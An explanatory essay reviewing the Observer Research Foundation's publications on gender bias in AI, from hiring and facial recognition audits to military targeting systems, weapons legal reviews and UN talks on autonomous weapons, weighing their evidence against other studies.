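# The Observer Research Foundation on AI, gender and social inclusion

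## ORF and its account of how gender bias enters AI systems

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is an Indian policy think tank that began work in 1990. Its main office is in New Delhi, and it has offices in Mumbai and Kolkata and branches for the Middle East and America. By its own account, reproduced in ARCH India's *Observer Research Foundation (ORF)*, its first job was to bring economists and policymakers together behind an agenda for India's economic reforms. Its largest donor is the conglomerate Reliance Industries. According to ORF's lists of domestic and foreign contributions, Reliance gave core grants of 225 million rupees in the year to March 2025, about 41 percent of the money ORF declared. Google, Microsoft and the arms maker Lockheed Martin gave smaller sums.

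ORF publishes short online commentaries, longer footnoted issue briefs, and occasional papers. Its president, Samir Saran, took up AI and gender early. In *AI has a gender problem. Here's what to do about it*, Saran and Srikumar (2018) saw patriarchal stereotypes in sex robots, autonomous weapons and female-voiced assistants. More sustained work came from Shruti Jain in 2020, Mona (who publishes under one name) in 2022, Shimona Mohan in 2022 and 2023, and Anulekha Nandi in 2024 and 2025. Most of it is short policy essays that draw on other people's studies, so the strength of their claims usually depends on those studies.

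### Nandi's three phases

Gender bias in AI is a system's tendency to give worse or stereotyped results for people of one gender. ORF's fullest explanation of how it arises is in *From data to deployment* (Nandi, 2024), an essay for International Women's Day that divides the life of an AI system into design, development and deployment.

In the design phase, developers define the problem, then collect and prepare the training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system derives its behaviour. The way they define the problem can itself harm people. Nandi (2025), in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*, describes a case involving race and income, not gender, in which an algorithm for allocating health support predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. Disadvantaged patients had spent less because they could not afford care, so the algorithm could turn away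 people who were severely ill.

The data may also leave women out or not record gender. In all its writing on the subject, ORF recommends gender-disaggregated data, which records women and men separately, as a remedy. *The urgent need to address gender-bias in AI* (Jain, 2020) illustrates its value with an example from outside AI. In surveys in six countries, the World Bank separated data on women and men farmers and traced a productivity gap to the time women spent caring for their families. Pooled data would have shown low output but not the reason for it. A preschool programme in Mozambique then made such women six percentage points more likely to take up paid work.

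During development, builders try out models on the data, choose one and test it. Nandi worries about the categories and tests they use. Airport body scanners have a male and a female setting, so trans passengers face humiliating searches. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. When researchers trained them on Google News articles, the embeddings linked doctors with men and nurses with women. A developer who checks results for women as a whole may miss a failure that affects women of one caste or religion, so Nandi wants intersectional tests, which check results for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

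Once a system is in use, its errors affect people but are hard to detect. If a hiring program ranks a woman below a man with the same record, she does not find out, so evidence of unlawful discrimination emerges late, if at all. Nandi adds that people come to accept a system's results as normal when firms and public offices build it into their routines, which she calls misrecognition.

Some of the essay's evidence is old or beside the point. The claim that phone assistants do not understand the word "rape" goes back to a 2016 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, and Apple changed Siri's answers soon after the study appeared. The essay's car-crash figures (women are 47 percent more likely than men to suffer serious injury and 17 percent more likely to die) are about seat belts and crash-test dummies. They illustrate a long habit of treating male data as human data but do not measure how often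 AI systems fail women.

The scheme also fits best where the people deploying a system gathered its data themselves. Many now start from a language model that another company has trained, so the design phase took place elsewhere. Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, whose work appears in Rukhmabai's *When AI models reinforce gender disparities, women rewrite the algorithm*, looked at such models in reproductive health and gender-based violence services. Organisations there typically choose a base model for its accuracy and cost, and give limited thought to its biases.

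### Data, algorithms and people

Mohan's *Filling the Blanks* (2023) groups the same material by the source of the bias, which can be the data, the algorithm that processes it, or the people who make decisions along the way. The brief is about military AI, but this part is based on civilian systems.

On data, she cites a 2018 UN Women estimate that only 13 percent of countries have a dedicated budget for gender statistics. Her second source of bias operates even when the data is representative. In supervised learning, a person labels each example and the model learns to reproduce the labels. If annotators keep tagging nurses as women, the model applies that link to new pictures. It may also pick up a pattern in its own processing that nobody notices until a bad output appears. In her account, people are the catalyst because they choose the data, write the labels and decide whether a result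 looks wrong. These sources overlap, since a prejudiced label is a person's act that becomes part of the data.

Mona's essay, which appeared in Feminism in India's *Gender Bias In Futuristic Technologies* in January 2022, six days before ORF published it, draws finer distinctions between kinds of data bias. Coverage bias means that the data does not match the population the system will judge. Sampling bias means that the data was not collected randomly, and participation bias means that some groups refused to take part or dropped out more than others. Confirmation bias occurs when researchers sample or read data in ways that support what they already believed. These distinctions matter because a larger dataset may fix a gap in coverage but will not stop a researcher from reading it selectively.

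For the human source, the ORF authors rely mainly on the shortage of women in the field.

| Women's share | Group | Source and date given | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Coders worldwide | Survey, 2019 | Jain |
| 12% | AI researchers | UNESCO, 2019 | Nandi |
| 6% | Professional software developers | UNESCO, 2019 | Nandi |
| 21% | Technology roles at Google | No date | Nandi |
| 8% | Software professionals | Statista, 2022 | Mohan |

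The 12 percent and Google's 21 percent date back to at least August 2018, when *Wired* published both. The 12 percent came from a count of contributors to machine-learning conferences in 2017. Nandi's claim that only 10 percent of the women in Google's technology roles work on machine learning seems to misstate the same article, which found that women made up about 10 percent of the people on Google's machine-intelligence pages. The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2023* put women at about 30 percent of people working in AI, using a much broader definition.

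Whatever the right figure is, it does not establish that more women would make AI systems fairer. Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested this in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), an experiment in which about 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores. Biased training data, the first of Mohan's sources, caused most of the biased predictions. Women and minority engineers did not write less biased code than the others. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved the result. This supports mixed teams, though for a different reason from the one the ORF essays give.

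### What Gender Shades measured

ORF's authors cite *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, more than any other study. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by gender and skin tone, and used them to test three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The highest error rate among the three programs was 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

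A hypothetical example shows why nobody had noticed the disparity. Suppose a company tests its program on the faces of 100 darker-skinned women, with an error rate of about 35 percent, and 900 other people, with an error rate of about 0.8 percent. The program would make about 35 mistakes in the first group and 7 in the second, for an overall error rate of 4.2 percent. The company could advertise almost 96 percent accuracy, although more than four-fifths of the mistakes fall on a tenth of the faces. Splitting the results by gender alone helps only partly. If 400 of the 900 are lighter-skinned women, the error rate for all 500 women is 7.6 percent, which looks like a modest gap and still hides that the program fails about one time in three for darker-skinned women.

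Mohan makes an important error in writing that the software does "not recognise" darker female faces up to 34 percent of the time. The programs detected the faces but misclassified their gender. The study did not test whether they could match a face to a name or tell a person from an object. Nandi's audit paper describes the test correctly.

The figures are also out of date. When Buolamwini repeated the test with Deborah Raji later in 2018, all three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that this kind of bias can go unmeasured in products on sale, and that publishing the results and naming the companies can lead them to reduce it.

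### Three other pieces of evidence

Mohan also cites "a Stanford study" of 133 biased AI systems, 44 percent of which showed gender bias. Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi did the study at the Haas business school of the University of California, Berkeley, and published it in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in March 2021. They kept a list of publicly reported cases of bias in machine-learning systems since 1988. Of about 133 such systems, 59 showed gender bias and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. Because the list included only systems already found to be biased, the 44 percent does not measure how common gender bias is among AI systems in general. Mohan describes the figure accurately, since she does call the systems biased, but a reader could easily mistake it for the rate across all AI systems. Smith and Rustagi's article also breaks down the harms as percentages of the 59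 systems, such as 28.2 percent for reinforcing stereotypes, but these percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 59. All of them fit a total of 117.

The Apple Card is a weaker case. In November 2019 a husband and wife compared their limits on the new credit card and found his was 20 times higher than hers. The complaint spread, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation. Mohan, citing a news report from that week, writes that Apple's "sexist credit card algorithm" gave men more credit than women with similar or better histories, with no plausible explanation except gender. The department had published its findings in March 2021, more than two years before her brief. It had examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful discrimination against women by Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. Differences in income, debt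 and credit history explained the disputed decisions, and spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records. The department did criticise the bank for poor customer service and for failing to explain its decisions.

Some of the worry remains. Smith and Rustagi, whose article also uses the Apple Card, argue that women's thinner credit histories result from past discrimination, and a lender can follow the law while passing on its effects. But the card is not a proven example of a sexist algorithm, and Mohan's brief should have mentioned the finding.

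Amazon's hiring tool is a better-supported example. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had begun building a program in 2014 to score job applicants, and had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The program learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon abandoned the project and disbanded the team. Jain, Mona and Nandi all cite the case. Nandi writes that the model "screened out women's résumés", which is an overstatement because Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

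The case also complicates the remedy that all of them favour, which is to record data separately by gender. Jain suggests that a hiring algorithm comes to prefer white men when its data is not separated by sex or race. But Amazon's program could infer gender from ordinary words, without a separate field for it. Recording gender separately lets people count the results for women and men and detect a preference, but it does not stop a model from learning one.

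### From image search to language models

Jain's other examples belong to the same period. One is a University of Washington study in which women made up 25 percent of image-search results for "author" when 56 percent of American authors were women. By 2023 the discussion had turned to generative AI. In an interview with the Indian magazine Outlook, *Hypersexualising Women, Men Depicted As Warriors*, Mohan pointed to Lensa, an app that turned women's photographs into sexualised portraits and men's into warriors and astronauts. The article also cites an example from her research, a story that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote about two students choosing a university course, in which the boy liked science and technology and the girl loved painting. These are anecdotes, and a single story cannot show how often a model repeats the stereotype.

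Researchers have since run tests large enough to answer that, with conflicting results. Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi, in *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked, for each one, whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. David Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) tested 22 leading models on pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. All 22 chose the woman more often, in about 57 percent of cases overall.

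The two tests used different models and different tasks, which may fully explain why their results differ. A third study, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), by Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics, also suggests this. Rickman took the case notes of 617 people in social care, swapped the gender in each, and had models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described the men's health problems in stronger terms, with words such as "disabled" and "complex", while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. The ORF essays tend to present bias against women as a property of AI in general. In language models, it seems to depend more on the model and the task, which is a better argument for testing each model on its particular task than any the essays offer.

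### Audits, standards and the missing Act

In her 2024 essay, Nandi made recommendations for the Digital India Act, a law the government had proposed in 2023 to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000. She wanted the act to introduce gender-sensitive standards for AI, define gender-based harms and provide redress for them, and require bias tests of systems that serve consumers and the public, with publicly available results. She also wanted more women and gender minorities among the developers. She noted that external intersectional audits hardly existed beyond the research community. An earlier ORF commentary, *Auditing AI*, had also urged that forthcoming Indian legislation take account of audits.

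In her January 2025 paper, she describes what an audit would involve. An auditor typically feeds a system many inputs that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, and compares the outputs. She classifies audits by who conducts them, a scheme the AI Now Institute credits to Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. Companies conduct first-party audits on themselves and hire contractors for second-party audits. Journalists, academics or campaigners conduct third-party audits, such as *Gender Shades*, over which the companies have no say.

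Nandi finds problems with internal, contracted and independent audits. Internal teams have full access to the system, but outsiders have to trust them. She discusses two contracted audits. For one, the hiring company Pymetrics paid a university team $104,465 and had the right to see negative findings first. For the other, HireVue, also a hiring company, put its auditor's report behind a non-disclosure agreement and quoted it selectively, so that its products seemed to have been cleared of bias. Independent auditors have no such ties, but they often have no access to the model or its data. Nandi therefore proposes common procedures, rules on what auditors must disclose and when they are legally liable, and teams that include social scientists as well as statisticians. She concedes that the usual techniques for measuring and correcting bias often do not work for intersectional groups, which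 is a problem for the remedy she had pressed hardest a year before. Part of the reason is that each further division of the data leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the error rate less certain.

New York City has tried something close to her scheme. Since 2023, employers there who use automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary, with results for combinations of sex and race. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found summaries at 18. The law largely lets employers decide whether it covers their tools. Nandi reports a related criticism, that lobbying had narrowed the law's definition until it excluded most tools.

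India already had a standard when Nandi called for one. In 2023, the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre issued a voluntary procedure for rating the fairness of AI systems. Assessors measure the risk of bias, set thresholds for the chosen metrics, and then test the system under different scenarios. The 2024 essay does not mention the procedure, while the 2025 paper describes it at length and suggests it as a model for other developing countries.

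The proposal went no further because the Digital India Act never materialised. The government had still not put a bill before Parliament in September 2025, when Nandi (2025), in *AI Governance in India*, described a policy shift towards using existing laws and technical tools instead of a single AI statute. Her brief does not name the Act, but it repeats the call for audit standards and rules on auditors' liability, and says the government had overlooked the need for a trained auditing profession.

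The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released its India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to Gupta's *Bridging the Epistemic Gap*. Fairness and equity is one of their seven principles. IMA India's *Trust me, I'm an algorithm* points out that the guidelines are voluntary and set no penalties. India still has no law dedicated to AI. The guidelines therefore provide the standard Nandi requested, which firms may ignore, but none of the duties. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence in Indian workplaces* lists Indian statutes that bear on discrimination in hiring and at work, but finds no specific legal framework for holding employers accountable for biased algorithms. A woman rejected by such an algorithm would first have to find out that it had ranked her, and then argue her case from general equality law.

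## Shimona Mohan on gender bias in military AI

Shimona Mohan wrote ORF's two main briefs on AI in war while working at its Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. She has since moved to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. Her profile page there, *Shimona Mohan*, lists her as a researcher on security, technology and gender.

*Filling the Blanks*, the August 2023 brief, begins with the people who make and use weapons. Mohan borrows feminist scholars' idea of "militarised masculinities", the belief that real men are soldiers and real soldiers are men. Armed forces that hold this belief treat women who join as anomalies. Security officials class gender as a "soft" issue and technologists class it as an ethical one, so neither group sees it as part of their core job. Military AI therefore develops in what she calls a "gender vacuum".

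Mohan puts women at 8 percent of software professionals and at 0.3 to 20 percent of armed forces, depending on the country. She infers from these figures that biased systems are fairly likely to emerge. But neither figure describes the people who build weapons. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), a UNIDIR report by Katherine Chandler of Georgetown University on which Mohan draws, has more relevant figures. Women were 25 percent of employees in the US defence industry in 2019 and 22 percent of its senior leaders. Mohan's inference is also shaky because women engineers in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues wrote code as biased as men's. A mostly male team may well forget to check how a system treats women, as the word "vacuum" suggests, but Mohan offers no evidence that this has happened in a weapons project.

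Her other premise is that civilian software keeps its faults when militaries adopt it. Her earlier brief, *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), describes how Ukraine's defence ministry used facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers and people it suspected of working undercover, and how Azerbaijan steered drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict with the kind of vision software found in self-driving cars. She reasons that if the civilian version works badly for women, the military version may too. That is a fair reason to test the military version, but the size of any fault can't be inferred from the civilian one, because a drone's camera films people from different angles and distances than a phone's, and an army may retrain the software before using it.

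### Civilian men taken for fighters

Mohan describes two ways in which such systems could kill civilians. In the first, an army assumes that men are fighters and women are not, and deliberately uses facial recognition to target men and boys. Even if the software labelled every face correctly, the army would still kill shopkeepers and schoolteachers, because not all men are fighters.

Chandler explains how the same rule could get into a system without anyone writing it. Suppose developers train a targeting model on records of the war in Afghanistan, where age and gender helped decide whom soldiers could attack. The model would learn to link men of military age with targets, and women and children with civilians. Removing gender from the records might not help, because the model could learn the same pattern from clothing and weapons, much as Amazon's hiring tool did from ordinary words.

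Armies have applied this rule. *Militarising Artificial Intelligence* (Provan, 2025), a briefing for the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy in Berlin, cites a 2012 New York Times report on American drone strikes. According to the report, the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Provan presents this as a way of choosing targets, but the quoted text describes a way of counting the dead. It would still matter for AI, because a developer who trained a model on such counts would be using data that labelled civilians as fighters.

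The best-known case is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to rate people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) quotes a source who spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. In a passage that Common Dreams reproduces, the source added that the check was quick because it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. The army disputes the account and says, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2024) summary, that the system's output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions.

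This kind of check can catch only the mistake of marking a woman. The investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10 percent. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 95 of those 100 are men. The check would catch the five errors involving women but miss the 95 involving men. This supports Mohan's warning about civilian men, although here officers applied the assumption about gender after the software had finished.

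### Women taken for objects

The other danger Mohan describes is an accidental attack. Facial recognition already struggles to identify women correctly, she writes, so a weapon might mistake a civilian woman for a non-human object and attack her. *Managing Expectations* describes a fuller version of this scenario with an autonomous weapon, broadly one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once activated. The weapon has instructions not to attack humans, but its software mistakes a woman for an object because her race and gender both make errors more likely, so it attacks her without breaking its rules.

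Her evidence does not support a claim that strong. The 2023 brief relies on *Gender Shades*, which tested how programs label gender, not whether they detect people. Software can be good at one task and bad at the other. The 2022 version relies on the Berkeley list of 133 biased systems, which does not measure how often any of them fails to detect a person.

A missed detection would also not be enough for the weapon in this scenario to fire at her. The software would have to place her in a class of objects that it may attack, such as vehicles, and a detector that misses a person would usually register nothing. The likelier danger is that the weapon fires at something beside her without the software having counted her. DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026), the report of a meeting of 36 experts at the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance,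 describes this form of the risk, with the example of a system that does not recognise a minority dialect in the target area. Commanders have to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, so an undercount could make an unlawful attack look lawful.

Mohan repeated the claim after leaving ORF. *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2024 factsheet she wrote with Dongyoun Cho for UNIDIR, states that popular facial recognition tools do not detect certain faces because of gender or race, and links to *Gender Shades*. The factsheet also acknowledges that there is less research on bias in military AI than in civilian AI, in wording that closely follows Chandler's from three years earlier.

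### How little is known about military systems

Neither Mohan's briefs nor Chandler's report gives separate error rates for women and men in any military system. Chandler comes closest by quoting Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who said in 2020 that the data behind current systems did not represent the world's terrain or its faces.

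Chandler's main battlefield case shows how hard it is for outsiders to learn more. A UN panel reported that armed drones with autonomous target recognition might have hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in March 2020. Mohan cites the same report as evidence that AI is already used in war. Chandler is more careful, since it is unclear whether a person was controlling the drones and there is no information about the model they ran. The weapon's promotional video shows it exploding in front of a square target, a much simpler task than telling a fighter from a farmer.

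The field is small enough that a few think-tank papers stand out. *Falling under the radar* (2024), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists ORF's briefs and Chandler's report among the few exceptions to a general neglect of the subject. In a later paper, *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), Bruun and Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) expect bias to cause harm in subtler ways than policy debates suggest. SIPRI's longer study, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, draws on the informed judgement of an expert workshop, which is probably the best evidence available while armies don't publish their test results.

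### What the technical remedies could fix

Mohan wants training data that represents the people a system will be used on, and admits that someone would have to create much of it from scratch. Such data could reduce missed detections. If a detector overlooks women in long robes because its training pictures include few of them, adding more should improve it. Adding pictures would do little to help civilian men, who may already appear often in the data with the wrong label.

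Collecting the data is also a problem. Mohan follows Data2X, a group within the UN Foundation, in suggesting the use of information from gadgets and online activity. But Chandler points out that most of the people without internet access are women and girls. Chandler also notes that the people a targeting system must represent well are people it may help to kill. This difficulty hardly arises with hiring or credit, and because of it a woman in a war zone might reasonably prefer to stay out of the dataset.

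Mohan also proposes gender training for developers, annotators, testers and operators. This could improve the labels, since a trained annotator might ask whether a young man with a gun is a fighter or a hunter, an example DCAF uses. Operators are harder to help. Provan cites research showing that people under stress and time pressure tend to defer to machines, even when they have contradictory information. Training will not change much if an officer has 20 seconds and needs to check only the target's sex. Participants in the Geneva meeting also worried about putting too much of the burden on end users.

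Explainable AI (XAI) methods show people why a system produced a given output. The 2023 brief recommends XAI toolkits from Google, Microsoft and IBM so that military developers can find gender bias in opaque systems. A good explanation might show that a model had marked a man as a fighter mainly because of his clothes.

A year earlier, Mohan had been much more doubtful. *Managing Expectations* describes two approaches to XAI. Developers can use models simple enough for people to follow, which limits what the models can do, or they can add a separate program that explains a complex model's output afterwards. Such a program may give one explanation and leave out another, for example by pointing to a horse's tail when the background of the photograph mattered just as much. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA started a programme on XAI in 2016, and its evaluations showed that users could perform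 worse because of the effort of interpreting explanations. Several countries had announced military XAI projects, but Mohan found no monitoring of their progress. She concluded that XAI was "just another tool" and warned against treating it as a box to tick.

*Filling the Blanks* cites the earlier brief in a footnote but leaves out the doubts raised there. Those doubts matter here because an explanation usually concerns one output, whereas bias is a pattern across many. An officer who learns that a system flagged a man for his phone contacts cannot tell from this whether it flags civilian men more often than civilian women. Finding out requires counting how often it flags each group. Fairlearn, the Microsoft toolkit Mohan lists under XAI, is actually designed to compare results between groups, so it is more useful for her purpose than an explanation would be.

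Mohan gives a single sentence to her last technical measure, threat modelling that considers gender. In computer security, threat modelling means working out before release how a system could fail, how people could abuse it and who would suffer. Asking these questions separately about women and men would take little extra work. This measure is also the best suited to addressing the profiling of men, since a developer who foresaw that use could leave out the function that sorts people by sex, though it cannot restrain an army that wants the function.

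### Where Chandler goes further

Chandler and Mohan had professional ties. Mohan commented on Chandler's report, and Youth4Disarmament's *Shimona Mohan* lists a study of gender and arms control in Asia that she co-wrote for UNIDIR in December 2021. Chandler and Mohan agree on where bias comes from and that more women and more gender experts should be involved.

Chandler expects less from engineering, however. Software may overlook women soldiers and mislabel civilian men, and troops could disguise themselves as civilians to fool it. She concludes that there is "no straightforward technological fix". She asks for independent audits that use different scenarios from the training data. Image recognition programs can perform much worse on unfamiliar pictures. Programs that scored 97 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, fell to between 50 and 55 percent on photographs of objects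 at odd angles in cluttered rooms. For some systems, particularly those that identify people, she would add a review by an international committee of experts. She also supports moratoriums or bans on military AI that could continue or worsen gender-based harm, a step that Mohan's brief does not propose.

Her report also covers other military uses of AI. A recruitment program might pass over qualified women because few women served in the past, and a voice-control system might not recognise a woman pilot's voice. These cases are less dramatic than a drone attacking a woman by mistake, but the evidence for them is stronger, because researchers have found the same faults in civilian hiring and speech software.

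Mohan's account had widened by August 2025, when Charukeshi Bhatt of the think tank Carnegie India interviewed her for a podcast. *Military AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Bhatt and Mohan, 2025) separates a system's inherent risks from the risks of applying it. The inherent risks include biased data, design flaws, attacks that exploit the system's weaknesses, and users who trust it too much or too little. The applied risks include misuse in targeting, escalation through miscalculation, and AI's power to magnify nuclear and cyber threats. This division explains her two scenarios better than the 2023 brief did, because failing to detect a woman is an inherent fault that engineers can work on, while profiling men is a misuse that a more accurate system could make easier.

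### Whether to remove bias from a weapon at all

*Filling the Blanks* does not address the objection that removing bias may make an unacceptable weapon look acceptable. A system that recognises women and men equally well may still use sensor data to select people to kill. Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) comes close to this position in a speech at the UN, *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), arguing that bias in a weapon might be deliberate, since someone could program it to attack people with particular markers. Acheson adds that the largest AI producers are rejecting attempts to reduce bias anyway. This raises the question of whether to put AI into military systems at all. In its submission to the UN, WILPF calls prohibition "the only responsible path".

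Chandler cites research that suggests how correcting bias could legitimise weapons, a claim Acheson does not make outright. The study, of AI ethics guidelines in Ireland and the United Kingdom, found that the guidelines reassured investors and the public and helped to deflect regulation. A certificate of gender fairness could likewise reassure people about a targeting system and help to deflect regulation of it.

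The best reply comes from Provan, who shares Acheson's aim. Provan wants states to keep AI out of the military altogether, but recommends that developers and users reduce gender and racial bias in the meantime, because disarmament will take a long time and civilians need protection now. Chandler adds that a ban on autonomous weapons would leave many other military uses of AI untouched. The reply is persuasive for systems that an army has already used, such as Lavender. For a weapon still in development, it depends on whether reducing bias works. The Geneva report says that nobody can eliminate bias entirely, and finds no evidence so far that developers can reduce it enough to comply with the law of war. It suggests that the risk may justify restricting some systems, particularly in crowded cities and in conflicts where it is hard to tell who is a fighter.

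## Gender in weapons reviews and UN talks on autonomous weapons

Restrictions of that kind need legal backing. In her 2023 brief, Mohan examines two possible sources of it: states' legal reviews of their own new weapons, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. She finds little lasting attention to gender in either.

### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, requires member states to determine whether using any new weapon they develop, buy or adopt would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Military lawyers usually do this with help from engineers and doctors. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and limit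 its effects on civilians. They can clear the weapon, reject it, or clear it with conditions, such as using it only away from towns.

Autonomous weapons are harder to review. A soldier with a rifle decides whom to shoot, so reviewers can leave most of that question to training and orders, but an autonomous weapon's choice of target is partly built into its software. Reviewers need test results showing how often the weapon mistakenly targets civilians, and a software update can make those results obsolete.

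Mohan mainly objects that armed forces and allied research agencies review their own weapons, and nobody outside checks their conclusions. They do not share methods or metrics, and when she wrote, states had not managed to agree even on voluntary exchanges of good practice. More than 170 countries have joined the protocol, but only a few are known to conduct reviews.

India has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Mohan writes that international law requires all countries to review new weapons, and that Article 36 adds a specific procedure for the protocol's members, but lawyers disagree about whether states outside the protocol have a separate duty to conduct reviews. Every state has a duty not to use prohibited weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reasons that a state can hardly meet that duty without checking its weapons. The United States,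 which never ratified the protocol, has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own defence policy. India could do the same, but Article 36 does not oblige it to, and a brief published in New Delhi should have mentioned that.

### Breaking the results down by gender

Mohan takes her legal remedy from Andrea Farrés Jiménez, who proposed it on the website Just Security in 2022. A state would conduct its Article 36 review as usual, then break down the results by gender to see how the weapon might affect women and men differently. The review team would also include gender advisers, or others trained in gender and military matters. Mohan knew of no country that did this.

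Suppose testers run a weapon through simulated attacks near 1,000 civilian women and 1,000 civilian men, and it wrongly selects 10 women and 90 men. The overall error rate is 5 percent, but the breakdown by gender is 1 percent for women and 9 percent for men. A commander who relied on the overall rate would badly underestimate the danger to a crowd of men.

The gap between the error rates for women and men would not in itself make the weapon unlawful under the rules on indiscriminate attacks, which protect civilians of either sex. A weapon that wrongly selected 9 percent of both women and men would be worse. Breaking down the errors by sex is useful because lawyers could respond to the high rate for men by restricting where the weapon may operate.

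The proposal depends on tests that record the sex of the people involved, and a legal review does not generate such data by itself. An army that keeps its reviews secret would also keep the breakdown by sex secret, so the proposal does not address the lack of outside checks that Mohan criticises. It also might not cover a system like Lavender, which recommended targets to officers, because states disagree about whether such software counts as a weapon or a means of warfare.

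UNIDIR's 2024 factsheet on autonomous weapons also calls for gender reviews within national legal reviews, and it links to the ORF brief. Mohan co-wrote the factsheet, so this is evidence that she took the idea with her to Geneva, but it is weak evidence that the brief persuaded anyone else.

### From delegations to data

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The treaty has 128 member states, including India. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems first met in 2017, and the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill chaired it for its first two years. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a text.

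According to the UNIDIR factsheet, the discussions in 2017 and 2018 touched on gender perspectives and gender balance in the delegations. Women still make up about a third of the diplomats at arms control meetings like these. From 2019, delegates also discussed gender and racial bias in data and algorithms, as a question of both ethics and weapon performance. From 2021, they treated gender bias as part of risk mitigation, which is one of the group's 11 agreed guiding principles.

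Mohan found that the group's 2021 report specifically mentioned data that can amplify gender or race bias. Delegates continued to raise gender bias in 2022 and 2023, including in connection with legal reviews, but Mohan found no mention of bias of any kind in an advance version of the group's 2023 report. In 2024, several states submitted a working paper on ways to address bias in autonomous weapons, and UNIDIR held a side event on the same theme.

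Mohan writes that many countries asked to replace "gender biases" with "social biases", a term she considers more politically neutral. She does not name the countries or give their reasons. Chandler gives one reason in an opinion piece in the Khaleej Times, written as the group prepared to meet in September 2021. The draft at the time referred to "social biases, including gender and racial bias", and some states opposed this partly because they wanted more research on whether AI systems are biased at all.

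Chandler replied that researchers had already documented such bias in civilian systems, such as software that overestimated women's risk of reoffending. She argued that the gaps in military research were no reason to ignore the possible consequences. She also proposed a gender audit covering a system's design, testing and use, and called for particular care with data from wartime relief so that nobody could later use it as a weapon.

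The opponents had a point about the lack of military evidence, but that is a reason to ask armies to test their systems, and deleting the reference removes one of the few prompts to do so. A better argument for the general term is that it also covers age, disability and dialect. The 2021 draft already covered these, because it named gender and race as examples of social bias. Without the examples, a state can report that it has checked for bias when it has tested its software only on different kinds of terrain.

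### What the recent drafts contain

Mohan wrote about the group's deadlock in a January 2023 ORF essay, *Catch (20)22*, and called the group "essentially gridlocked" that August. It began to make progress later that year, when the CCW's members instructed it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair developed a draft, called the rolling text, from 2024 onwards. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 supported that position a year later.

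The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) restores a reference to bias but not to gender. Under one clause, states should take measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, "unintended bias, including bias in ...". A separate clause covers automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, notes that the chair's team added the words "prevent and mitigate" in that version and removed a reference to AI models.

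The word "unintended" covers Mohan's case of a woman whom the software fails to recognise, but not her other case, in which an army deliberately profiles men. The draft prohibits attacks on civilians, but an army that assumes all men are fighters would deny that it was attacking civilians. The draft applies only to autonomous weapons, so it would usually exclude systems whose output an officer approves before each strike, even though its clause on automation bias could help where officers approve targets in seconds.

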